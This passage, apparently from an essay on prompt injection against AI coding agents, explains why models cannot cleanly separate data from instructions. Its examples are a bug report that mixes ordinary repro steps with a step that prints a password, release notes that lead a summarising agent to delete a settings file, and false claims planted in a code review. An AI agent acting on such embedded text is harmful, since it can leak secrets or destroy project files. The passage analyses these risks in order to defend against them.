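A build system can store an outsider's file, or compare it with an older version, without running any of it. A model can't read text without being open to its influence, because every token in its input can affect its next prediction. The model needs that same influence to produce useful output about the text.

Many tasks require an agent to act on what a stranger wrote. A good bug report lists the steps that reproduce the problem, and an agent that fixes the bug has to follow them. An agent that ignored every outside instruction would be safe from this kind of attack but couldn't do the job. The volunteers want the agent to follow the steps for parsing a date but refuse a step that prints a password. No separator can distinguish these steps, because both are in the same report.

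Even without an attacker, a model can act on instructions that somebody wrote for human readers, which Hines and colleagues describe as "accidental" injection. If a contributor writes release notes telling users to delete an old settings file, an agent asked only to summarise the notes might delete the project's own settings file.

Text can also mislead a model without instructing it. In a code review, a stranger might falsely claim that a security specialist has already checked a function. That claim is data, and a model that perfectly separated data from instructions could still be misled by it.

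Parameterised queries don't keep false data out of a database either. A false entry does no harm there until somebody relies on it, whereas a model may begin to rely on a false statement as soon as it reads it. An agent comes closest to merely storing a text when it leaves the text unread, as the privileged model does in the dual-model pattern. That works for moving a bug report from one place to another, but the volunteers wanted an agent that could tell them whether the report was right.
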